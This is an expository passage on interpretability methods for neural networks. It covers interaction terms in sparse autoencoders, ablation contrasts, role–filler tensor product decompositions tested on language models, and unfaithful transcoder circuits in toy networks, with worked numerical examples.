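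PolySAE's squared sums are never negative, so the interaction term probably has a nonzero average, which the bias and the linear term can offset. Deleting the whole term would shift every activation in the same direction. Replacing the term with its average over tokens is better because it removes only the term's variation.

The term also contains the squares and cubes of single latents, which one should delete separately from the products of different latents. If deleting the whole term raised the loss by 0.10, for example, and deleting only the products raised it by 0.01, PolySAE would mostly be correcting individual latents.

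Injection works in the opposite direction, by adding vectors to the model's activations on a prompt that could continue with "Starbucks" but doesn't mention it. The test compares three additions: dᵢ + dⱼ, that sum plus cᵢⱼ, and that sum plus another vector of the same length as cᵢⱼ. A random vector is again a lenient control, and the interaction vector of an unrelated pair would be a harder one. If the vector for "star" and "coffee" makes "Starbucks" more likely and the vector for "Canada" and "oil" doesn't, then the later layers respond specifically to the direction of the "star" and "coffee" vector.

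### The two-by-two test

A two-by-two test compares the model's output with both features present, with each alone, and with neither. If f is some measure of the output, the contrast is

f(both) − f(star only) − f(coffee only) + f(neither)

and it is zero if the two effects simply add. Take an activation in which both latents are active, and remove one or both of their contributions while leaving everything else as it was. Removing either latent also removes their interaction vector, because the product is then zero. A fifth run keeps both latents and removes only the interaction vector.

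The numbers in the table are invented. The output is the model's score (logit) for the word "Seattle", where Starbucks has its headquarters.

| Star | Coffee | Interaction vector | Logit for "Seattle" |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | absent | 1.0 |
| on | off | absent | 1.2 |
| off | on | absent | 1.5 |
| on | on | removed | 2.0 |
| on | on | present | 4.7 |

The contrast is 4.7 − 1.2 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 3.0. Without the interaction vector, it is 2.0 − 1.2 − 1.5 + 1.0 = 0.3. So the later layers produce 0.3 by themselves when both latents are present, and the interaction vector accounts for the other 2.7. If an unrelated vector of the same length raised the fourth logit only from 2.0 to 2.1, it would be fair to say the model uses this interaction vector.

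A contrast of 3.0 would be much weaker evidence without the fifth run, because later layers can combine features that the dictionary only adds. Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured this effect for ordinary SAEs by extending the test from 2 latents to 16. On each prompt, they removed random subsets of the 16 most active latents and recorded the model's response. They then predicted its response to new subsets, first by adding up the individual effects and then by including extra terms for pairs. They tested six behaviours in each of three models (Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B).

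Predictions made by adding up individual effects ranked new subsets almost correctly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978. Including terms for pairs raised the correlation to 0.996 and improved the predictions in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. The pair terms also beat an equal number of randomly chosen three-way terms. The typical contrast was therefore small but not zero, even though an ordinary SAE's decoder contains no products.

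The effects of larger changes can be much less additive. When Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B with combinations of 16 published SAE directions and measured its response to 1,400 exam questions, the directions' individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained. Adding terms for pairs of directions reduced this to 39%.

They also replaced the latents' contributions with random rotations that had the same total. The SAE's own contributions came closer to adding up than the rotated ones in every comparison. For subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B, individual effects left a median of 2% of the variation unexplained for the SAE and 12% for the rotated version. This is some evidence for additive dictionaries, since it suggests that their latents are fairly good units for predicting the model's behaviour.

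The choice of f can also create a contrast. If the four logits are −4, −2, −2 and 0, the effects add exactly, so the contrast is zero. Converting these logits to probabilities for a yes-or-no answer gives 0.02, 0.12, 0.12 and 0.50, and the contrast becomes 0.28. Logits are therefore usually a better choice than probabilities, though effects are not guaranteed to add on any scale.

Redundancy is another cause of non-additive effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) studied attention heads in GPT-2 Small that copy the right name in the IOI task. Some of these heads are backups that take over when the main heads are removed. Removing the three main heads lowered the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from 2.57. Removing eleven heads, including the backups, lowered it by 1.30, although their separate effects add up to 0.67. When the same number of heads was chosen at random,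 the effect of removing them together was roughly the sum of their separate effects.

The sign of the contrast helps distinguish redundancy from composition. If either feature is enough by itself, the four outputs might be 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the contrast is −1. If the output requires both, the four might be 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the contrast is +1. So a compound like Starbucks should give a positive contrast for words related to it, while backups like those in IOI give a negative one.

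The dictionary can also distort the test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that even a single direction in the activations has infinitely many perfect TopK reconstructions, and that in some of them removing a feature can leave an arbitrarily large error. Suppose two latents point 80° to either side of the true direction and add up to a vector of length 1. Each contribution has a length of about 2.9, but they mostly cancel. Removing both leaves an error of 1, while removing only one leaves an error of about 2.9. The model might react strongly to this unusual activation, and the test would then show an interaction between two latents that together represent only one feature. Checking that the activations with one latent removed still look like real ones would help guard against this.

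### A composed direction is still a direction

A sceptic could accept strong results from all these tests and still object to calling cᵢⱼ an interaction. The next layer receives the brand direction as one vector in a sum, and its weights act on that vector in the same way whether we describe it as the product of "star" and "coffee" or as a single Starbucks latent. An additive dictionary with that latent would pass the same deletion and injection tests.

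The two descriptions predict different things about how the model produces the direction and how it treats other combinations, although the sceptic is right about any single compound at a single layer. If the brand direction comes from combining two features, removing "coffee" from an earlier layer should also remove the brand from the later one, whereas the direction should mostly survive if the model recalls Starbucks as a stored name. PolySAE also multiplies the strengths of the two latents, so doubling one of them in the earlier layer should roughly double the strength of the brand direction, while a stored name might only be present or absent.

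A stronger test uses regular combinations left out of training, such as new verbs with "-ing", because only the compositional description predicts their effects. Researchers can also replace one part of a combination and check whether the model behaves as if the new part had been in its input, as McCoy and colleagues did with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS. I think such evidence would largely answer the objection, but Koromilas and colleagues did not collect it for PolySAE.

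### Interactions in the model's own nonlinearities

Instead of adding products to the decoder, one can look for interactions in the operations where the model combines features. In an MLP with a ReLU, the two-by-two contrast has an exact form for each neuron. If a neuron receives an input a from one feature, b from another and c from everything else, the contrast is

ReLU(a + b + c) − ReLU(a + c) − ReLU(b + c) + ReLU(c)

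With a = b = 1 and c = −1, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because the neuron fires only when both features are present. With c = 1, it is 3 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 0, because the neuron is above its threshold in all four cases and simply adds the features' contributions. So whether two features interact can depend on the context.

The contrast at a neuron is at most the smaller of |a| and |b|, so two features that feed different neurons can't interact much in that layer. One can therefore rank millions of pairs with little compute by summing the smaller of |a| and |b| over all neurons, then compute the exact contrast only for the top pairs. The bound doesn't hold for the gated MLPs in many newer models, where each hidden value is the product of two values computed from the activation. In those models, two features will interact even if both keep a neuron active.

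Attention offers a more direct case, because it really does multiply features. For each token, an attention head computes a score for every token it can attend to. The score is a product of two vectors, a *query* from the attending token and a *key* from the other one. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, replaced both activations with sums of ordinary SAE latents. Apart from bias and error terms, the score then becomes

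Σ zᵢ z′ⱼ (dᵢᵀ W d′ⱼ)

where z and d belong to the attending token, z′ and d′ belong to the other token, and W comes from the head's own weights. Each term gives the contribution of one pair of features, and the model's weights determine its size.

Kamath and colleagues used this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, by asking it whether a banana is yellow. In some heads, "yellow" on one token and "banana" on the other raised the score, while "red" and "banana" lowered it. Other heads had the opposite pattern. They then weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one, only in the queries of these heads. The heads shifted their attention as predicted, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

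In another test, the model had to complete a second mention of "Aunt" with "Sally", a name from earlier in the text. Removing the features for an aunt's or uncle's name from the keys of the relevant heads made the model predict generic names for aunts instead. This effect required changing 3–10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads compensate. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

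These experiments give stronger evidence that the model uses the combined terms than any available for PolySAE, because changing one factor of a specific product inside the model had the predicted effect. But they don't favour a compositional decoder, because an additive dictionary described each token and the products appeared only in the attention score. These products also combine features on two different tokens, whereas PolySAE multiplies latents on the same token, so success in one case doesn't imply success in the other.

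The method also explains only part of the attention pattern. A head divides its attention among all the tokens, so a high score for one token matters only relative to the others. Kamath and colleagues still have to look for important competing tokens by hand. Errors in the SAEs also hide some of the inputs.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) studies these products without an SAE. It splits the joint space of queries and keys into interpretable components with only a few dimensions each. A head gives a high score when the features in the query and the key line up within one of these components. Each unit of this description is therefore a matched pair of subspaces, which comes from the multiplication that the head performs.

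## Role and filler decompositions in language models

Attention heads multiply features from two different tokens. A model may also need a product within a single activation, for instance to record who chased whom in a sentence. Tensor product representations (TPRs) would provide one. Smolensky (1990) developed them in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, partly in reply to critics who argued that neural networks could not adequately represent structured objects. Smolensky doubted that the networks of the time could learn such representations on their own. Later researchers looked for them in trained networks.

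### Binding and unbinding

To *bind* a filler to a role, one multiplies every entry of the filler's vector f by every entry of the role's vector r. The result, written f ⊗ r, is a table with a row for each entry of f and a column for each entry of r. The representation of a whole structure is the sum of the tables for its role-filler pairs.

Suppose "cats" is (1, 2), "dogs" is (2, −1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes:

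| | cats ⊗ subject | dogs ⊗ object | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First row | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Second row | 2, 0 | −1, −1 | 1, −1 |

"Dogs chase cats" has the same fillers and roles, but its sum has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), so the two sentences now have different sums.

*Unbinding* recovers the filler of a given role. For the subject, it uses the vector u = (1, −1), whose dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0 with the object role. The dot product of u with the first row is 3 − 2 = 1, and with the second row it is 1 + 1 = 2, which gives (1, 2), or "cats". For the object, u is (0, 1), and the same steps give (2, −1), or "dogs". Unbinding is linear, so a later layer could do it with ordinary weights.

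Exact unbinding requires that no role vector is a weighted sum of the others, so the role vectors need at least as many dimensions as there are roles. With more roles than dimensions, unbinding is only approximate. If every role has the same vector, both sentences get the same table and their word order is lost. Researchers call this a *bag of words*.

An activation is a list and not a table, so the tools flatten the table and apply a learned linear map:

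x̂ = b + W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …)

For each role, W(f ⊗ r) equals that role's own fixed matrix times f. The scheme x + Ay from Wattenberg and Viégas has this form, with the identity as the first role's matrix. McCoy and colleagues note that all the major proposals for binding by multiplication are special cases of the equation with W(f ⊗ r), so a good fit supports the whole family without favoring any one member.

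### Fitting the equation to a network

In DISCOVER, a method from McCoy and colleagues, the experimenter first chooses a *role scheme*, a rule that assigns a role to each element of the input. In the list Q M Z C, a left-to-right scheme gives Z the role "third", and a right-to-left scheme gives it "second from last". A bidirectional scheme uses both positions, and a neighbour-based scheme uses the M before Z and the C after it.

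Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, W and b to bring x̂ close to the network's activation. The experimenter then replaces the activation with x̂, without further training, and counts how often the network still produces a completely correct output.

DISCOVER computes x̂ from the labelled input and never receives the activation, so it can't score well by copying it, as an SAE in principle could. But this requires the experimenter to know in advance which fillers and roles to look for.

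*RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method for recurrent networks, which read their input one element at a time. For a network trained to repeat lists of digits, the substitution worked more than 99% of the time with bidirectional roles, 87% with left-to-right roles and 11% with right-to-left roles. But for four sentence encoders trained on natural text, a bag of words approximated them nearly as well as any structured scheme on most tests, which suggests that their training hadn't required much structure.

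In *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*, Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) let the tool learn its own roles. They applied it to a network trained on SCAN, the task of translating short commands into sequences of actions. When they edited the network's activations according to the structure they had found, its output changed as they had predicted.

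In the first of the 2026 experiments, McCoy and colleagues trained four kinds of network to copy a list of up to six letters, reverse it, or interleave letters from its two ends. With bidirectional roles, the average accuracy after substitution was at least 0.973 in all 12 combinations of network and task, and above 0.99 in 11 of them. The bag of words failed in all 12. They then trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the input order doesn't matter. The bag of words worked reasonably well there, so the method doesn't find order in every network.

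A scheme with more roles has more parameters and could fit better for that reason alone, but a large number of roles clearly isn't enough for a good fit. The neighbour-based scheme had 729 roles and did worse than the bidirectional scheme with 21. Part of this failure was unavoidable, because different lists can have the same neighbour-based description, as A A B A A A and A A A B A A do. Lists of distinct nouns don't have this problem, yet in language models' activations for such lists, 301 roles based on the preceding word also did worse than 12 bidirectional ones. Schemes with many roles have fewer training examples for each role, which may have hurt their fit.

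### From letter lists to language models

Language models have no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues first looked at the activation for the period at its end in seven models, including Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20b. For each model, they trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding words from the period's activation. When they gave this network DISCOVER's approximation of that activation instead, it reconstructed all of the simple subject–verb–object sentences.

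On sentences with more varied grammar, the reader did better with the approximations than with the real activations. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.96. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the model's activations follow the role–filler pattern with some noise, and that DISCOVER supplies a clean version of the same pattern. A simpler explanation is that DISCOVER receives the words themselves, so it can restore words that the activation had partly lost. Either way, the approximation is not strictly faithful, because a faithful one would make the reader fail on the same sentences. The reader is also separate from the language model, so its success doesn't show that the model's own later layers use this structure.

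For GPT-OSS, McCoy and colleagues therefore dropped the reader. They replaced the activations of every input token that could differ between prompts, at all 25 layers, and let the model itself generate the answer. They used six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting what a short Python program returns, and three ways of rewriting a sentence (into the passive, into the present tense, or as a question). The experiments took more than 3,000 GPU hours, which is why they tested only one model.

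Under the best role scheme, each token's activation contains that token and every earlier one, and each role combines the positions of two tokens. In "The spy helped the poet", for instance, the activation for "poet" contains "spy" in the role "subject noun, inside the representation of the object noun". GPT-OSS was nearly as accurate with activations built from this scheme as with its own, and the largest gap was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. Schemes in which each activation held only its own token did worse on all six tasks.

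These substitutions overwrite each layer's work on the input instead of explaining it, so they test only a description of the model's states. McCoy and colleagues don't claim that the network computes tensor products. GPT-OSS also kept its own activations for the tokens it generated, which probably matters for arithmetic. A sum of separate contributions from two numbers can't directly contain their product. For example, multiplying 2 or 3 by 4 or 5 gives four products, and 15 − 12 − 10 + 8 = 1, whereas the same calculation gives zero for any sum of separate contributions. GPT-OSS therefore presumably multiplied the numbers after the part of the prompt that DISCOVER replaced.

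These descriptions also fit partly because of the information in the role labels. In arithmetic, a number's role included whether it was negative and which operators came before it. In the sentence tasks, a hand-written parser supplied the grammatical positions. All the prompts came from templates or small grammars, so it's unclear how well such descriptions would fit ordinary text, where nobody has a complete list of roles.

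A successful scheme includes the distinctions that the output depends on, but it may also include distinctions that the model doesn't represent. McCoy and colleagues explain that bidirectional roles can perfectly fit a network that only counts from the left, because DISCOVER can learn to ignore the half of each role that counts from the right. They also used the same pairs for all 25 layers of GPT-OSS, although they think the layers likely encode different information.

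### Editing one pair

Replacing a whole activation can't show whether the model responds to its parts. But because the pairs add up, an experimenter can exchange one and leave the rest alone. To change the list Q M Z into Q M U, one computes

x − W(Z ⊗ third) + W(U ⊗ third)

where x is the network's real activation. Soulos and colleagues introduced this kind of edit. In GPT-OSS, changing one word requires the same exchange at every later token that contains the word, and at every layer.

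McCoy and colleagues tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, each on 100 examples. On average, GPT-OSS responded as if it had been given the edited input in 90.3% of cases. When they changed a number in an arithmetic problem, the answer changed correctly 97.8% of the time. Changing which function a Python program called worked in 95% of cases.

Some of the edits changed only a role. In one example, GPT-OSS was given "The economists stopped the polite tourists". When the experimenters moved "polite" from the object to the subject, the model behaved as if the sentence were "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Moving adjectives worked 98% of the time in the present-tense task. Moving relative clauses worked 95.8% of the time, even though one of the verbs had to change from singular to plural.

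McCoy and colleagues tested whether these edits change a word's grammatical position or only its place in the word order. They compared pairs of edits that move an adjective between the same two places in the word order but between different grammatical positions. In one sentence, "popular" moves from a phrase describing the subject to the object itself. In the other, it moves from the object to a phrase describing the object. If only word order mattered, each edit would also work on the other sentence. Edits succeeded at least 94% of the time on sentences with the matching grammatical structure. On sentences with the other structure, they succeeded at most 7% of the time for prepositional phrases, but up to 61% of the time for relative clauses. The edits therefore depend mostly on grammatical structure and partly on word order.

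Editing only the token in question worked almost as well for changing a filler, but much less well for changing a role. GPT-OSS seems to store a word's identity mostly at that word's token and to spread information about structure over the later tokens.

*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) compares edits computed from the role–filler equation with *activation patching*, in which an experimenter copies an activation from one prompt into another. Zhang and McCoy used prompts of the form "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and patched in activations from a prompt with a different subject. The two methods had almost the same effect, with a correlation above 0.999 across layers and token positions in OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20b.

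This is much better causal evidence than there is for PolySAE, because the edits change the proposed terms and the model responds as predicted. But an additive dictionary with one latent for each role-filler pair, such as "Z in third place", could pass the same tests.

### Withholding pairs from the fit

A good fit isn't conclusive either, because DISCOVER is flexible enough to imitate a dictionary with a separate vector for each filler-role pair. In the letter experiments, 26 letters and 21 bidirectional roles make 546 pairs. Giving each pair its own 64-dimensional vector would take 34,944 parameters, and DISCOVER has about 26,600 trainable parameters. In the noun-list experiments, its filler and role vectors are long enough to give every pair an independent vector.

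The two accounts make different predictions about pairs missing from DISCOVER's training data. Suppose C never appears in third place. If the network combines letters and positions systematically, DISCOVER can learn the vector for C from lists with C elsewhere and the matrix for "third" from lists with other letters in third place, then multiply them to get the vector for C in third place. If the network uses an unrelated vector for each pair, the training data don't determine the missing one.

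McCoy and colleagues compare the results with a generous baseline. If the list is A M C D Q W, and DISCOVER was not trained on any list with A first, C third or D fourth, a method without systematic binding could still place M, Q and W correctly. It would then have to guess the order of the other three letters, with a 1/3! = 1/6 chance of being right. For n withheld pairs, the baseline is therefore 1/n!.

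DISCOVER's accuracy was usually far above this baseline. While tuning the method on the middle layers of Gemma, Llama and OLMo, McCoy and colleagues got accuracies of 0.86 to 0.90 on examples with five withheld pairs, where the baseline is 1/120. On GPT-OSS with two withheld pairs, where the baseline is 1/2, accuracy was 0.94 for syllogisms and rounded to 1.00 for the Python and sentence tasks. The final tests used other withheld pairs, and accuracy was again well above the baseline in most settings.

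DISCOVER failed to clearly beat the baseline in three cases: the ordinary transformer that interleaved letters, GPT-OSS on arithmetic, and the first layer of some language models. In the tuning runs, arithmetic reached only 0.43 with two withheld pairs. There are only ten digits, and the experimenters withheld three from each position, so perhaps DISCOVER had too few examples to learn how a position changes a digit. Another possible explanation is that GPT-OSS stores numbers in context without systematic binding. The test doesn't show whether a failure comes from the tool or from the model.

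In several settings, success also depended on a penalty that pushes DISCOVER to use fewer dimensions for its fillers and roles. Without the penalty, accuracy in the three language models fell from between 0.86 and 0.90 to 0.00. This makes sense if fillers have as many dimensions as there are words, because a word may then have its own direction, and the training data don't determine what an unseen role does to that direction. With fewer dimensions, the other words constrain what the role does.

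The penalty matters so much that it might have created the pattern it was meant to reveal. McCoy and colleagues checked the test on two networks whose encodings they had built themselves. One used a tensor product representation with random filler and role vectors, and the other used an independent random vector for every filler-role pair. DISCOVER fitted both networks well when trained on all the pairs. When some pairs were withheld, it generalised to them on the first network but failed completely on the second. This confirms that testing on withheld pairs can distinguish a compositional encoding from one with a separate vector for each pair, which a good fit to the training pairs can't do.

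Zhang and McCoy found the same kind of generalisation with a similar method. They studied recurrent networks that copied or reversed lists of numbers, and withheld one number from each of the six positions. On lists with at least one withheld number-position pair, substitution worked 94% of the time on average, but only 82% of the time for one of the networks that copied lists.

These experiments withheld pairs from DISCOVER but not from the networks, which had seen such combinations in training. A regular pattern among familiar combinations doesn't guarantee that a network will handle a new one correctly. McCoy and colleagues illustrate this with word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" may lie close to "queen". If "queen" had been missing from the training text, nothing would have moved its vector there. A useful next experiment would be to insert a withheld pair into GPT-OSS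 through an edit, which would test both whether the pattern is systematic and whether the model uses it.

### An SAE built from roles and fillers

A role–filler decomposition is partly compositional and partly additive, because it multiplies each filler by its role and then adds the results. If we treat each role–filler pair as a latent, the decoder is an additive dictionary, since adding "cats as subject" moves the activation by the same vector whatever the object is. Unlike in an ordinary additive dictionary, the vectors for "cats as subject" and "cats as object" must be built from the same vector for "cats".

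Zhang and McCoy use this observation to build an SAE. To get the latent for "cats as subject", they approximately invert W to recover the table, unbind the subject, and take the dot product of the result with the vector for "cats". In the example above, unbinding the subject gives (1, 2). Its dot product with "cats" is 5 and with "dogs" is 0, so the latent for "cats as subject" is active and the one for "dogs as subject" is not. All these steps are linear, so they combine into one row of ordinary encoder weights, followed by a ReLU. The decoder is the encoder's pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has.

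Zhang and McCoy tried this on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. That gives 159 latents, with 77 for subjects, 77 for objects and five for verbs. The table shows the share of variance explained by the role–filler equation, by the SAE built from it, and by a trained TopK SAE. The first three models produce sentence embeddings, and the last three are language models, for which Zhang and McCoy used the activation at the period.

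| Model | Role–filler equation | SAE built from it | Trained TopK SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 0.74 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Zhang and McCoy also measured how reliably a latent takes a higher value on sentences that contain its pair than on those that don't. The constructed latents scored between 95% and nearly 100%, and the TopK latents between 73% and 98%. The TopK SAEs weren't given the pairs and had to learn them, so lower scores were to be expected.

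For the language models, the constructed SAEs explain far more variance than the equation they come from. An SAE computes its latents from the activation and can give each one any positive value, while the equation uses only which words are present. The construction also sets no threshold that would force most latents to zero. Much of the reconstruction may therefore come from passing the activation through 159 adjustable numbers, so the reconstruction isn't good evidence for the role–filler structure.

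The derivation matters more for comparing the tools, because the latents it constructs are the echo features that Wattenberg and Viégas predicted. The success of SAEs therefore isn't evidence against role–filler structure, and evidence for that structure doesn't make the SAE's latents wrong. Unlike reconstruction error, the withheld-pair test can detect how those latents are related.

### What adding the pairs leaves out

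The evidence from DISCOVER supports products of a word and a position. PolySAE proposes products of two contents, such as "star" and "coffee", which a sum of role–filler pairs does not include. The experiment on "the actor will see the chef" still gives a hint about such products, because the sentences are so simple.

Every sentence has the same template, so its subject, verb and object determine the activation at the period. The filler and role vectors had enough dimensions to give each of the 159 filler-role pairs any vector. The equation could therefore express any sum of one vector for the subject, one for the verb and one for the object, but nothing that depends on a combination of words. It left 26% to 36% of the variance unexplained in the three language models, so either the training fell well short of the best fit or a sizeable part of the activation depends on such combinations.

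Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse for language models because nobody trained the period's activation to represent a sentence. That may be true, but anything else the activation represents must still depend on the same three words. Imperfect training probably explains some of the gap, because with the same settings and a different split of the sentences, the equation explained 96–99% of the variance in the embedding models, up from 90–94%.

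Measuring what an additive fit misses requires no training. Because the dataset contains every combination of subject, verb and object, simple averages give the best additive fit. The vector for "actor as subject", for example, is the average activation over all sentences with that subject, minus the average over all sentences. Whatever remains after subtracting the overall average and a sentence's three vectors from its activation comes from the words in combination. Deleting that remainder and running the later layers would show whether the model uses it.

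## Trying the tools on models whose computation is known

If deleting an interaction vector from a language model's activation changes the output as predicted, the model probably uses that vector. But researchers can't tell from this result how earlier layers produced it. If they already know how a network computes its output, they can compare a tool's explanation directly with the true mechanism.

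This comparison can uncover errors that reconstruction accuracy does not reveal. *Sparse Transformer* uses a five-layer language model trained on children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 are active on any token, so researchers know exactly which vectors add up to the MLP's output. A transcoder with 8,192 latents, 8 of them active on each token, reproduced one layer's output with a normalised error of only 1%. Yet the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest latent was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for an SAE. In an ordinary model, researchers could not have checked the vectors, and the 1% error would have suggested that the transcoder was almost completely successful.

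A tool's failure on a small network whose computation is known shows that the training objective allows a certain mistake, but not how often the tool would make that mistake on a large model. A success is weaker evidence, because small networks have few features and little superposition. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their synthetic benchmark a "controlled lower-bound test", since an SAE that fails on data built to fit its assumptions is unlikely to work on a real model. For a tool with interaction terms, the corresponding test would use data whose features interact.

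### A latent for a repeated input

The toy network in Olah's note on unfaithfulness takes a list of numbers and outputs the absolute value of each:

yᵢ = |xᵢ| = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each number xᵢ has its own two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative, so the numbers never interact. In the training data, each xᵢ is either zero or a random value between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this network learns almost exactly the same neurons.

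Olah then replaced about 5% of the inputs with a single point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder grew an additional latent, whose contribution to the output was

p × ReLU(k(p · x) − b)

where k and b are learned numbers. With k = 1 and b = 2, for instance, the latent has the value 3 − 2 = 1 at p and writes exactly p. It stays off when only two of the three numbers are 1. The ordinary latents for these three numbers tilted so that they were no longer active at p. The original network has no neuron for p, so the transcoder had memorised something that the network hadn't.

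The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Representing p takes three active latents without the additional latent and only one with it. If p makes up a fraction r of the inputs, adding the latent reduces the average number of active latents by 2r, so with a penalty of strength s, the sparsity term in the loss falls in proportion to s × r. This fits Olah's finding, from varying both r and s, that their product controlled whether such latents formed.

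Both the network and the transcoder give the right output at p, but they respond differently when one number changes. At (1.1, 1, 1, 0, …), the first three outputs of the network are (1.1, 1, 1), while the latent with k = 1 and b = 2 gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). The *Jacobian*, the table of derivatives of each output with respect to each input, captures this difference. For the first three numbers at p, it looks like this:

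| Output | Network: effect of x₁, x₂, x₃ | Transcoder: effect of x₁, x₂, x₃ |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₂ | 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| y₃ | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |

Olah therefore tried adding a penalty for the difference between the two Jacobians:

‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

The penalty sums the squared differences between corresponding entries. In the table, six entries are 1 instead of 0, so the penalty is 6. Comparing the weights would be less useful, because reordering a layer's neurons, or doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, changes the weights but not what the layer computes. Neither change affects the Jacobian.

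Computing full Jacobians would be very expensive. For an MLP in GPT-2 Small, each has 589,824 entries per token. A cheaper method multiplies both Jacobians by the same random vector v and averages

K‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖²

over many choices of v, where K is a constant that depends on how long v is. If each entry of v is +1 or −1 at random, K is 1. In the example, the two products then differ by (v₂ + v₃, v₁ + v₃, v₁ + v₂), up to sign. The squared length of this vector is 12 when all three signs agree, which happens a quarter of the time, and 4 otherwise. The average is 6, the same as the full penalty.

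In the toy model, this penalty removed the latent for p, though the latents for the three separate numbers remained slightly tilted. Olah describes the work as very preliminary and doesn't claim it is the ideal solution.

A transcoder can match the Jacobian by exploiting a weakness in a penalty on the sizes of its latents. For example, a latent that computes ReLU(10x − 9.99) has a value of only 0.01 at x = 1 but a slope of 10, so it can correct the Jacobian while adding almost nothing to the penalty. A penalty closer to counting the active latents helped considerably, because it is almost as large for a weak latent as for a strong one.

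Superposition causes another problem, because a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian exactly when features share neurons. Suppose a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other features. When the feature is present, Olah expects the Jacobian to have one large component for the feature itself and nine small ones for whatever else those neurons do. A good transcoder should ignore the small components.

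This makes measurements on real models hard to interpret. On layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the MLP's Jacobian and a transcoder's. Nearly all of it came from latents that closely copied a single neuron, and the remaining latents alone reached only about 0.05. Nobody knows how high a faithful sparse replacement would score, so 0.3 isn't necessarily bad.

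Olah's transcoder had an additive decoder, but its encoder still combined three numbers that the network handles separately. A decoder with products could make a similar mistake without the additional latent. It could switch off the latent for x₃ at p and write the third output using the product of the latents for x₁ and x₂. This would save one active latent each time p occurred, but it would cause an error in y₃ whenever x₁ and x₂ were both positive on other inputs.

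### Two steps rewritten as one

Matching Jacobians constrains how a network's outputs respond to its inputs. If the network has several layers, even a perfect match doesn't determine the steps in between. This matters for *cross-layer transcoders* (CLTs), whose latents each read the input of one layer but have a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. CLTs are designed this way so that when several layers may be building up the same feature together, the CLT can represent it once instead of once per layer.

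*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange and colleagues, 2026) tests this design on a network with hand-set weights. The network computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. Each input is 1 or −1. The first layer has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1)
f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1)
h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The second layer has a single neuron,

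i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

which is 1 only if both XORs are true.

With enough sparsity pressure, the CLT reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 inputs using only first-layer latents. Eight of these acted as a lookup table. Four each activated on one of the four inputs that make the answer true, and wrote both layers' outputs. Each of the other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled the corresponding outputs. Per-layer transcoders, whose latents write only to their own layer, also reconstructed the network perfectly, but their second layer read e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does.

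The CLT thus describes two direct routes, one from the inputs to the intermediate values and one from the inputs to the answer. In the real network, the answer depends on the intermediate values, and cutting the connection between the layers destroys the answer.

Lange and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts, because a latent that is already active can write to later layers with almost no increase in the penalty. Some penalties do increase with the length of a latent's decoder vector, but they join its vectors for all layers into one and use the length of that. Writing a vector of length 1 to each of 12 layers then adds √12, or about 3.5, to the penalty, while 12 separate latents would add 12.

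For the Boolean task, one can work out how many active latents different accounts would need on average over the 16 inputs.

| Account | Latents | Average number active |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own neurons | 5 | 1.25 |
| First-layer neurons, with products writing the answer | 4 | 1.00 |
| One latent for each input with at least one true XOR | 12 | 0.75 |

In the second account, a decoder with products could write the answer without a second-layer latent, because (e + f)(g + h) equals i on all 16 inputs. It would correctly describe the answer as a combination of the two XORs but leave out the neuron that combines them. Interaction terms alone wouldn't stop the training objective from favoring a lookup table.

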